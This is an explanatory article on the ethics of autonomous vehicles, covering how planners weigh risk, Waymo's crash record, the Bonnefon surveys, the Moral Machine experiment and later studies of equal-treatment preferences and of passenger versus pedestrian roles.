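# How to decide the moral rules for autonomous vehicles: surveys, moral theory and design

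## What has to be decided about how a driverless car behaves?

An autonomous vehicle (AV), or driverless car, is a road vehicle that does all the driving itself, at least in set places and conditions. Regulators call the hardware and software that do the driving an automated driving system (ADS). The ethics of autonomous vehicles is the study of the rules such a system should follow when its behaviour affects people's safety. These rules cover how much room to leave a cyclist, how fast to pass a school gate, how hard to brake with a van close behind and, very rarely, whom to hit when the car can no longer avoid hitting someone. Somebody has to settle these matters before the car goes on the road. Since the early 2010s, philosophers, psychologists, engineers and lawyers have argued about the right answers and how they should be reached.

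### How the software picks a path

A driverless car drives by repeating a cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data, which perception software turns into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software then estimates what each object will do next, usually as several possibilities with a probability attached to each. For example, a cyclist will most likely ride straight on, but may swing out around a drain cover. Software called the planner then generates candidate paths, each of them a line along the road with a speed at every point. It gives each path a score, called its "cost", and picks the path with the lowest one. The car steers and brakes to follow that path.

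In a much simplified form, the cost is a weighted sum:

cost = (w₁ × risk of harm) + (w₂ × delay) + (w₃ × discomfort) + (w₄ × departure from traffic rules)

The moral choices are mostly in the weights and in what "risk of harm" includes. Some developers have moved from hand-written sums to training a neural network to produce the path, largely from recorded driving. The code in such a system need not state how much weight a cyclist's safety gets. The developer still decides which driving the network should imitate and which outcomes training should reward, so there is still a weighting, but it is harder to find and challenge.

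In one ordinary case, a driverless car comes up behind a cyclist on a wide urban road, with a lorry alongside in the next lane. The gap between the cyclist and the lorry is 4.3 metres and the car is 2 metres wide, which leaves 2.3 metres of clearance to divide between the two sides. Every extra centimetre the car gives the cyclist brings its passenger closer to the lorry. The figures below are purely illustrative and show expected serious injuries per billion such manoeuvres.

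| Path | Harm to cyclist | Harm to passenger | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass 1.7 m from the cyclist, 0.6 m from the lorry | 2 | 5 | none |
| B: pass 1.5 m from the cyclist, 0.8 m from the lorry | 4 | 2 | none |
| C: stay behind until the lorry has gone | 1 | 1 | 10 seconds |

Between A and B, B has the lower total, 6 against 7, if an injury counts the same whoever suffers it. If the designers count the cyclist's injuries double, because the cyclist has no steel shell and gains nothing from the passenger's trip, A has the lower total, 9 against 10, and the car moves over by twenty centimetres. C is safer than either, but the planner will choose it only if ten seconds of delay count for less than the injuries it avoids, so someone also has to decide how much a second of delay counts relative to an injury.

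Almost none of those billion manoeuvres ends in a collision, but each involves a choice about who bears the danger. This is usually called risk distribution, meaning how a car's way of driving divides the chance and severity of harm among passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and others. The example is realistic. The transport researcher Noah Goodall pointed out in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2016 that a Google patent described a car that adjusts its position within its lane to suit the traffic on either side. With a large truck on the right and a small car on the left, it would move closer to the small car. This seems like sensible defensive driving, but it also moves risk onto the people in the small car, who have no say in it.

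### Crash dilemmas

Most public discussion has instead been about the crash dilemma, in which every available manoeuvre harms someone and the choice of manoeuvre determines who is harmed. For example, the brakes fail and the car can hit either a pedestrian on the crossing or a concrete barrier, which would kill its passenger.

The model for such cases is the trolley problem, which the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in a 1967 paper on abortion. A runaway tram will kill five workmen unless its driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. Foot asked why steering towards the one seems permissible, but it seems plainly wrong for a judge to frame and execute an innocent person to stop a riot that would kill five.

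Crash dilemmas are rare, and thought experiments treat their outcomes as certain, whereas cars pass cyclists constantly, each time with a very small probability of harm. The car's planning software, though, treats the two similarly. It scores candidate paths, and a dilemma is a moment when every path scores badly. Unless engineers have written a separate rule for emergencies, the weights that determine how much room the car gives a cyclist also determine whom it hits in a dilemma. Philosophers dispute how much trolley cases can teach, but whoever sets the weights has taken some position on both kinds of case, perhaps without noticing.

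### A decision made in advance

Human drivers face the same situations, but nobody asks them for a moral theory. A driver who swerves away from a lorry and hits a cyclist has had perhaps a second to act. Other people may call the result a tragedy or careless driving, but hardly a policy. The philosopher Patrick Lin argued in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2015) that the people who program a car do not have this excuse. Because they work without time pressure, what would be a reflex in a driver looks more like premeditation in a programmer. Programmers can't foresee a particular emergency in detail, but they can foresee the type of emergency, which is what the weights apply to.

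Goodall made a similar point in 2014, in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*. Driverless cars would almost certainly crash sometimes, even if every sensor worked perfectly. Some of their decisions before those crashes would have a moral component, and there was no obvious way to put complex human morals into software.

An organisation also makes the decision for every car in its fleet. Waymo, the Alphabet-owned company that runs the largest American service, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. If each of 20,000 cars overtook fifty cyclists a day in the conditions of the table, the fleet would do so 365 million times a year. Choosing B over A would mean about 0.7 more seriously injured cyclists and 1.1 fewer injured passengers a year. A company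 can calculate this effect beforehand, though no single driver could notice an effect of that size.

Repetition matters for cautious rules too, because hesitation that is a nuisance in one driver can block streets when a whole fleet shares it. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a power cut in December 2025 that put out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated each dead signal as a four-way stop and sometimes asked a remote team for confirmation before going on. The requests came in faster than the team could clear them, and cars blocked streets as they stood clustered at dark junctions with their hazard lights on. Nobody was hurt, and the cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions.

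### Where the cars drive, and how often they crash

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some cities, though the fleets remain small. The market research firm Berg Insight put the world total at 6,500 vehicles at the end of 2025 (Malinga, 2026, *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*). Most services are in the United States, China and the Middle East, with recent launches in Europe, South Korea and Singapore. Waymo alone averages more than half a million paid rides a week. Stumpf counts 15 cities in Waymo's network as of September 2026, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was in 30 cities by October, apparently including test sites, and had covered more than 390 million kilometres of automated driving, according to a report on the company's quarterly results (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

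The fullest crash record is Waymo's own. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault, and reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, and 82% fewer with any injury. The second figure rests on 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. The gain is uneven across types of crash:

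| Injury crashes over the same distance | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the injury crashes that remain. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police-reported human ones. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often, according to Smart Cities Dive. The remaining danger therefore seems to come largely from behind,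 and it partly depends on how sharply a car brakes for a pedestrian. Braking can shift risk between the pedestrian ahead and the people behind, much as a car's position in its lane can shift risk between a cyclist and a lorry.

The institute also found that the cars crashed less often overall, though by a smaller margin. From 2021 to 2024, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles of a kind people would normally report to the police, against 4.06 for human drivers. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

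Figures like these are easy to misuse. California's regulator counts any contact, however slight, as a collision. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that by this count Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026. Comparing that rate with the 4.06 for human drivers would make the cars look worse than people, but the two figures measure different things. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) still cites a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The mileage has since grown almost fortyfold and the percentage has barely changed, which is a reason to trust it.

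Waymo's benchmarks, however, leave out freeways, and its main cities get almost no snow. The most important limit is that nobody can yet say how the cars compare with human drivers on deaths. American drivers have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so they would be expected to have only three or four over the whole distance Waymo has covered. With numbers so small, chance could explain a large difference in either direction. A Waymo can also be involved in a death without being to blame. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after another car struck him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

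Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, draws the moral conclusion from the record that people hold machines to a standard they never apply to themselves, and that people die because of the delay. This is a strong argument for allowing the cars on the road, but it does not show how to set the weights. A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still divide the remaining danger unfairly, and Waymo states that its crash comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

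### From what people prefer to what is right

There are broadly three ways to decide the rules. The first is to ask the public what a car should do, through surveys and experiments. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online game about unavoidable crashes. The second is to apply moral theory, which means starting from general principles, such as doing the least total harm, and working out what they imply on the road. The third is to use design methods, which means identifying the people a car affects and what they value, then turning those values into requirements that engineers can build and test.

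Surveys and design methods both face the problem David Hume described in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. If a survey found that 70% of car owners want their car to keep away from the lorry, even at the cyclist's expense, turning that finding into a rule would require a further premise, perhaps that the majority should decide or that widely shared moral judgments are usually sound. The cyclist may well reject the first premise and doubt the second, and a larger survey would not answer those objections.

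Preferences may still matter a great deal. The right rule protects no one if nobody will ride in a car that follows it, and people who had no say in the risks they bear have a fair complaint. But these are themselves moral arguments and need to be defended as such. Moral theory starts from claims about what ought to be done, but its principles conflict and someone has to choose among them. Hume's problem returns in design methods when the people consulted value incompatible things and the engineer still has to enter a number for the distance to the cyclist.

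## What do people choose when a crash cannot be avoided?

Research on public preferences about crash dilemmas largely began with six online surveys in 2015. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked participants whether a car should kill its own passenger to save people on the road, whether they would buy such a car, and whether the law should require it. The surveys had 1,928 participants, according to *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated reprint of the version that *Science* published in 2016. All were US residents who earned 25 cents each through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks.

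### Approving of a car and buying it

In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that could either kill its one passenger or run over ten pedestrians. Most (76%) thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger, but fewer (67%) thought carmakers would actually program cars to do so. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of deaths), and the median answer was 85.

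Approval of killing the passenger depended heavily on how many pedestrians it would save. In the second survey, that number ranged from one to 100. Only 23% approved when it would save one pedestrian, but support became strong at about five. So these participants thought that one person should be sacrificed to save several, not that pedestrians should take priority over passengers as such.

The third survey asked people to imagine riding in the car with someone else, in some cases a member of their family. On average, they still rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of the morality scale. But their median rating of how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. A median of 19 means that half the participants rated their own likelihood of buying the car at 19 or lower, not that 19%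 of them would buy it.

The fourth survey shows most clearly what put buyers off. Participants divided 100 points among different programs according to how moral each was, then how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and finally how likely they were to buy it. A car that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase. A car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three measures. People were apparently willing to own a car that would kill one person to save ten, as long as they were not that person.

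### Why this is a social dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues call this pattern a social dilemma, meaning a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all of them do. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that a person's risk of dying in such crashes has two parts. On foot, the person faces 1 unit of risk if other people's cars minimise deaths and 6 units if those cars protect their passengers. In their own car, they face 3 units if it minimises deaths and 1 unit if it protects them. The totals are:

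| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Own car minimises deaths | 4 | 9 |
| Own car protects its passenger | 2 | 7 |

The protective car lowers its owner's risk by 2 units, whatever other people buy. But if everyone buys one for this reason, everyone has a risk of 7, when they could all have had 4.

The usual solution is a law that binds everybody, as with compulsory vaccination for schoolchildren, but the participants did not want one. In the fifth survey, they rated the morality of the sacrifice at a median of 70 out of 100, whether a human driver or a program made it, but their average support for legally enforcing it was below the midpoint in every version of the question. Support was highest for a program that saved ten people, but even then the 95% confidence interval for the average was only 33 to 46. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood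 of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be both necessary and counterproductive. A rule that saves a few lives in rare dilemmas could cause more deaths than it prevents if it keeps people from using cars that are safer in general. The reasoning is sound, but it relies on people's guesses about whether they would buy a product that did not yet exist, made just after they were asked to imagine their own death. The researchers warn that attitudes formed when a public issue is new may not last. The market has also developed differently from the one they imagined. In 2026, most driverless cars that carry the public are taxis, whose passengers do not choose the software. If any temptation to favour passengers remains, it is mainly among companies competing for riders.

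### The Moral Machine

The six surveys varied only a few things at a time, mostly the number of lives at stake and who was in the car. The same three researchers then joined a larger group that wanted to test many features of a crash at once, in as many countries as possible. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting online game, which opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. By December 2017, it had collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

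Each scenario shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed. Two pictures side by side show what happens if the car stays on course and if it swerves. Each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares the other, and the player clicks on the outcome they prefer. The characters come from a set of 20 that includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

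Each session has 13 scenarios. Twelve of them test species, number of characters, age, sex, fitness and social status, with two scenarios for each factor, and the thirteenth is completely random. In those twelve, the software also randomly varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, which brings the total to nine factors. The six kinds of dilemma allow 1,421,927 combinations of characters, and the three additional factors multiply this by 18, giving about 26 million possible scenarios. An ordinary survey could cover only a small fraction of these, so the researchers needed millions of players.

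Some rules for building the scenarios affect how to interpret the results. The two groups are the same size except in dilemmas about number, where one group has the same characters as the other plus one to four more. No scenario involves a choice between two groups of passengers, because that would require a second car.

### From clicks to an average effect

Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a technique familiar from market research, to infer preferences from participants' clicks. Participants choose between outcomes whose features vary at random, and the analyst then works out how much each feature affected the choices, without asking participants how much they value youth or obedience to the law. Because the features vary at random, a young group is as likely as an old one to be inside the car or in its path, so if people spare the young more often, the groups' positions cannot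 be the reason.

The result for each feature is its average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much that feature changes a group's chance of being spared, averaged over all the other features. For age, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Take every dilemma about age and treat its two groups as separate records. Score a group 1 if the player spared it and 0 if not.
2. Sort the records by their other features, such as whether there was a crossing signal. Within each combination, find the share of young groups that players spared and the share of old groups.
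3. Average these shares over the combinations. The website showed scenes without a crossing signal more often than scenes with one, so the researchers weighted the records to stop the commoner scenes from dominating.
4. Subtract the average for the old from the average for the young.

The answer was 0.49. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, and exactly one of them survived, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. If p is the probability that players spare the young and q the probability that they spare the old, then:

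p + q = 1 and p − q = 0.49, so p = 0.745 and q = 0.255

Players spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%. These figures could mean either that a quarter of players always saved the old or that most players sometimes did.

The size of the age effect also depends on how the researchers built the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues point out that it would have been about half as large if the website had included as many dilemmas between groups of similar age as between younger and older groups. In similar-age dilemmas, a young group survives half the time whatever people think about age. Including them would have brought p down to about 62% and q up to about 38% without any change in what people believed. "Young" is also relative, since some dilemmas set a child against an adult and others set an adult against an elderly person.

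Averages can also hide how much people's choices depend on the circumstances. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) breaks down some of the Moral Machine's age dilemmas by crossing signal. In one set with female characters, players saved the young 89% of the time when the young were crossing legally, 84% when there was no signal and 66% when they were crossing illegally. The plain average of the three is about 80%. An engineer who programmed a car with that average would give it a rule the players did not follow, because their choices varied with the signal.

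### The nine preferences

From strongest to weakest, the worldwide effects were:

| Rank | Players tended to spare | Rather than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans | Pets |
| 2 | More characters | Fewer characters |
| 3 | The young | The elderly |
| 4 | Pedestrians crossing legally | Pedestrians crossing illegally |
| 5 | People of higher status | People of lower status |
| 6 | The fit | The large |
| 7 | Women | Men |
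| 8 | Pedestrians | Passengers |
| 9 | Whoever survives if the car stays on course | Whoever survives if it swerves |

The first three have much larger effects than the rest. The last has an effect of only 0.06, so players let the car stay on course about 53% of the time and made it swerve about 47%. This is surprising, because the difference between causing a death and letting one happen has been central to the trolley problem since Foot. The format may partly explain the result, because when players have to click on one of two pictures shown side by side, staying on course looks like as much of a choice as swerving.

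The fifth preference, for people of higher social status, is the most uncomfortable. The published figure compares executives with homeless people, and players favoured the executives more strongly than they favoured women over men or the fit over the large. In the random scenarios, where the researchers could compare single characters with an ordinary adult, players were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl, 16 points less likely to spare a cat, and less likely to spare a criminal than a dog. Awad and colleagues state that they do not endorse valuing any human above another, and do not suggest that cars should discriminate on any of these grounds.

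The slight preference for pedestrians over passengers is hard to reconcile with the 2015 surveys, in which only 23% approved of killing a passenger to save one pedestrian, but the questions were different. Bonnefon and colleagues asked specifically about a car that sacrifices its passenger, while the Moral Machine result is an average over cases in which the passengers die if the car does nothing and cases in which the car has to swerve to kill them.

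The overall pattern does not seem to be specific to the website. *Life and death decisions* reports a simplified version that varied one feature at a time. Its results closely matched the worldwide effects as long as participants had to choose one group to kill and could not opt to treat the groups equally.

Players' own characteristics mattered little. After a session, 492,921 people filled in an optional survey about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. When Awad and colleagues put all six traits into one statistical model, none changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1, and none reversed a preference. For example, men and women both spared women more often, though women did so more strongly.

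### Three clusters of countries

Where players lived made more difference. Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 players, which gave each country a profile of nine numbers. They put the nine effects on a common scale, then used a program that started with every country on its own, joined the two most similar, and went on joining until it had built a family tree. The tree had three main branches:

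- **Western:** North America and much of Europe, with the Scandinavian countries close together and the Commonwealth countries close together.
- **Eastern:** Japan, Taiwan and other Confucian countries, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, together with France and some territories that it once governed.

The Eastern countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young over the old and high-status people over low-status people, while the Southern countries had a much stronger one. Southern players also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. The three clusters differed little in their preference for pedestrians over passengers or for people crossing legally over those crossing illegally.

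The labels are only approximate. On a finer division of the tree, France's nearest neighbours include Hungary, Slovakia and Mongolia. When the researchers cut the tree into nine groups and compared these with an established map of world cultures, about 59% of countries were in a group dominated by their own culture, well above what random grouping produces.

The differences are also easy to exaggerate, because the analysis shows how countries compare with one another, not what players in each country prefer. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) puts the same data on a scale from 0, for the country with the weakest preference, to 1, for the country with the strongest. For saving the larger group, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0.00, but Japanese players still preferred to save more people. Players in every country on the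 scale preferred to save the larger group, the young and people of high status, though the strength of these preferences varied between countries.

Some of the variation is correlated with other facts about the countries. The table gives rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two measures put the countries in the same order.

| Countries with more of this | had a stronger preference for sparing | Correlation |
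|---|---|---|
| Individualism | the larger group | 0.50 |
| Individualism | the young | 0.43 |
| Income inequality | people of high status | 0.41 |
| Income per head | people crossing legally | 0.34 |
| Rule of law | people crossing legally | 0.30 |
| Female health and survival, relative to male | women | 0.29 |

These relationships are moderate, and Awad and colleagues do not claim to know what causes them. They suggest that collectivist cultures put more emphasis on respect for older people, and that people in countries with weak institutions are used to seeing rules broken and judge jaywalkers less harshly. In a country one standard deviation higher on the rule-of-law index, the preference for sparing people who cross legally was only about 3.4 percentage points stronger.

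The link with inequality has at least two possible explanations. People who see inequality every day may come to accept it. Or, as the study's supplement suggests, richer people may have been over-represented among the players, especially in unequal countries, and may have favoured characters like themselves. If the second explanation is right, a car built to match its country's answers would favour people rich enough to buy one.

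### Later studies

The Moral Machine website also had a "classic" mode, with three versions of the trolley problem and no driverless cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people. In all three versions, one death prevents five. "Switch" is Foot's tram case, except that a bystander, not the driver, diverts the vehicle. In "Loop", the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the vehicle hits the one worker and stops. In "Footbridge", a man pushes a large person off a bridge to slow the vehicle. On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the three versions ranked in this order in all 42 countries.

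The same numbers of people are saved and sacrificed in all three cases, yet support falls by 30 points between the first and the last. People do want to save the greater number, which is the Moral Machine's second-strongest preference, but less so when this requires physical force or using someone's body as the means. The main game doesn't test these conditions, because nobody in it serves as a human buffer. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma (2022)*, which also compared Eastern, Southern and Western countries, supports the general point that the circumstances of a sacrifice affect how people judge it.

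Acceptance of the sacrifice varied widely between countries. It was higher where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, with a correlation of 0.67 in the Switch case. Other research has found that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, and the 2020 study suggests that this matters more to people who cannot easily replace lost friends. Survey answers may therefore partly reflect which opinions are safe to hold. The study also warns against drawing conclusions about East and West from a few countries. Many earlier comparisons set the United States against China or Japan, which are near opposite extremes even within their own regions.

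Nobody seems to have repeated the Moral Machine experiment with people on anything like the original scale. The closest recent work is *Trust in Moral Machines* (Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden, 2026), which recruited 300 people in one country from each cluster (the United States, China and Mexico). Participants read one of eight descriptions of a car, which varied in how automated it was, whether it protected its passengers or served the greater good, and how serious an accident was. They then rated how far they trusted the car to perform well. The study is closer to the 2015 question of which cars people will accept than to the Moral Machine's question of who should survive. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) reran the Moral Machine design on a larger scale, with 52 AI models instead of people.

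### What the researchers ask of policymakers

Awad and colleagues write that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", although people often describe their Moral Machine as a proposal to let the public vote on whom cars should kill. They add that their data should not be the final word even on what those preferences are, since the players were people who chose to take part. Their main argument is that, in practice, rules protect nobody if the public will not accept the cars that follow them, so policymakers need to know what the public thinks even when they decide against it.

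Germany's 2017 ethics code forbids cars to distinguish between people by age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the data. Without calling the German rule wrong, Awad and colleagues say that a government with such a rule has to be able to explain it, and should expect a severe backlash when a driverless car kills a child to spare an adult.

This argument avoids Hume's problem because its only moral premise is that saving lives matters, which few people would dispute. But the article is less careful near the end, where it describes deciding "as a community, what we believe to be right or wrong" and making sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". A community's considered view of right and wrong could be quite different from the average of the millions of quick clicks that the Moral Machine recorded.

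## Do the answers change when the questions are made more realistic?

Players of the Moral Machine viewed two certain outcomes from above and had to choose one. On a real road, a crash is uncertain, many victims survive, the brakes usually work, and the people involved are inside the car or in front of it. Psychologists have changed these features of the design, usually one at a time, so we can see which of the original preferences depend on them.

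### An option to treat people equally

The simplest change was to add a third answer. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that a forced choice between killing men and killing women can hardly show whether people want the car to consider sex at all, because the question presupposes that it should. They recruited samples in the United States and Britain that roughly matched each population in age, sex and ethnicity, and 2,352 people passed the attention checks. Participants answered general questions about how to program cars, one for each Moral Machine preference except humans over pets. About half had to pick one of two groups to save, while the rest could also say that the car should treat the two groups' lives equally.

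When people had to choose, 87.7% said the car should save women rather than men, but 97.9% asked for equal treatment when that was an option. These results are compatible, because a forced choice shows which group people favor when they must pick one, but not whether they want the car to favor either. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions. The exception was the question about the number of lives, where people still wanted the car to save the larger group.

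Bigman and Gray add a thought experiment about race, which the Moral Machine did not vary. If it had, the pooled responses might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want to share the road with racist cars. They think the same goes for sex, age and status. This is a good argument against treating forced choices as wishes, but it is less decisive about age. Plenty of people who would be ashamed of a racial preference would defend saving a child first, even after thinking it over. Part of the purpose of a survey is to find out whether age is like race in this respect.

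In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published in the same journal, the Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of the options. The first two mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third more attractive. They suggested that an equally accurate third option would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

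Bigman and Gray had foreseen something like this. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this option in the questions about sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues point out that on half of the questions support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points from the first study, and on one of them a small majority (53.1%) preferred to spare people who obey the law. Bigman and Gray's third study avoided the problem by asking 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and the other also considered personal features. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

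The reply also included new data from Moral Machine players, who could open a page after their 13 decisions with a slider for each of the nine preferences. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and a player who wanted equal treatment could leave it in the middle. The researchers had the final positions from 585,531 people who moved at least one slider. Players still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course, the most common position was the midpoint, which fits the weak effects in the game. The results conflicted only on social status, where players favoured people of high status in the game but chose equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues suspect that the game choices reflected an implicit bias that players would not want a car to act on.

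The sliders are weaker evidence than the size of the sample suggests. Each one started at an estimate of the player's preference, based on that player's own clicks, rather than in the middle, and the players had just spent 13 rounds deciding whom to kill. Awad and colleagues partly dealt with this by also analysing only the sliders that players moved, with much the same result. But someone who drags a slider towards the middle from far to one side may still leave it closer to that side than someone who starts in the middle would.

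They also argue that players who objected to considering age could simply have ignored it, and that if millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared. That is true, but this would have been hard for players. They would have had to invent their own policy, such as always letting the car stay on course, and stick to it while the website showed them babies and pensioners.

### What "equally" would mean to a car

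If each available path kills one person, an instruction to treat both people equally does not determine which path the planner should take. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) say that people's preference in such cases is better described as impartiality in the philosopher Bernard Gert's sense, which means that certain facts about the victims must not influence the decision. This excludes some reasons for choosing a path but provides none, so a further rule is needed. The car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between victims from one crash to the next.

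These rules can have very different results. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Staying on course is impartial but kills both. Choosing randomly among the three paths has a one-in-three chance of killing both. To avoid this, a designer would have to combine rules, for instance by limiting the random choice to the two paths that kill only one person.

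Paulo and colleagues tested the rules by asking 102 people to judge nine dilemmas. Each dilemma involved a choice between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, or a man and a woman, with one of the three rules as an impartial third option. Participants chose the impartial option 76.1% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67.0% when it meant a random choice, and 61.1% when it meant alternating. Their answers depended more on how the two people differed than on which rule was offered. They chose impartiality in 89.5% of the dilemmas about sex and 73.5% of those about status, but in only 41.2% of those about age, and in the remaining age dilemmas they always saved the child.

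That is a long way from Bigman and Gray's first result on age, and the difference seems to follow the wording:

| Third option offered | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the two groups' lives equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to save and kill without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

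The more plainly the third option describes what the car will do, the fewer people choose it. This matters little for sex, but for age it turns a large majority into a minority. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the samples differ and the last is small, and Paulo and colleagues call the comparison difficult. Still, this evidence doesn't support the claim that the public wants cars to ignore age, or the claim that it wants them to save children first.

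### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

Most early surveys asked people to judge as onlookers or to imagine themselves in the car. Few asked what the pedestrian would want. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, randomly assigned participants the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer, and reminded them of it under every picture. The pictures were simple sketches of a single-lane road with a pedestrian and an obstacle such as a boulder. The car could hit the obstacle and kill its passenger, or hit the pedestrian. Participants had 15 seconds to choose.

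In the first experiment, 325 people, mostly students, judged cases with one passenger and one, two, five or ten pedestrians. The second repeated it with 365 people from an online panel, whose average age was 49. In both, people in the pedestrian's role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, those in the passenger's role were the least willing, and observers were in between. All three groups became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose. Most people, including most of those in the passenger's role, agreed that the passenger should die to save two or more pedestrians.

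The next two experiments, with 312 and 388 people, reversed the numbers, with one pedestrian against up to ten passengers. As the number of passengers rose, people, even those who had the pedestrian's role, increasingly chose to hit the pedestrian. If participants had thought that pedestrians have a special claim because they did not bring the car, they would have kept protecting the pedestrian regardless of the number of passengers.

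Willingness to die for strangers is an easy thing to claim. So in a fifth experiment Mayer and colleagues checked whether people were trying to look good. They asked 1,380 people to imagine being a single pedestrian in the path of a car with five passengers. A third of them simply answered true or false to the statement that the car should sacrifice the five to save them. The others saw this statement together with a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December", and said only whether they agreed with both or neither, or with exactly one. Nobody can work out an individual's opinion from that answer, but the researchers could work out the proportion in the group. If π is the share who want the five to die and p the share born in November or December, the share λ who answer "both or neither" is:

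λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

German birth statistics put p at 0.158. If 56.8% of a group answer "both or neither", π must be about 0.40. The indirect method gave 40.1%, and the direct question gave 41.0%. The same kind of indirect question had revealed many self-flattering answers in another survey. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, 94.5% of people said they washed their hands properly when asked directly, but the indirect estimate was 78.1%. So the 60% or so who said they would give up their lives for five passengers were apparently not saying it to look good. They may still have been wrong about what they would do, which no questioning technique can detect.

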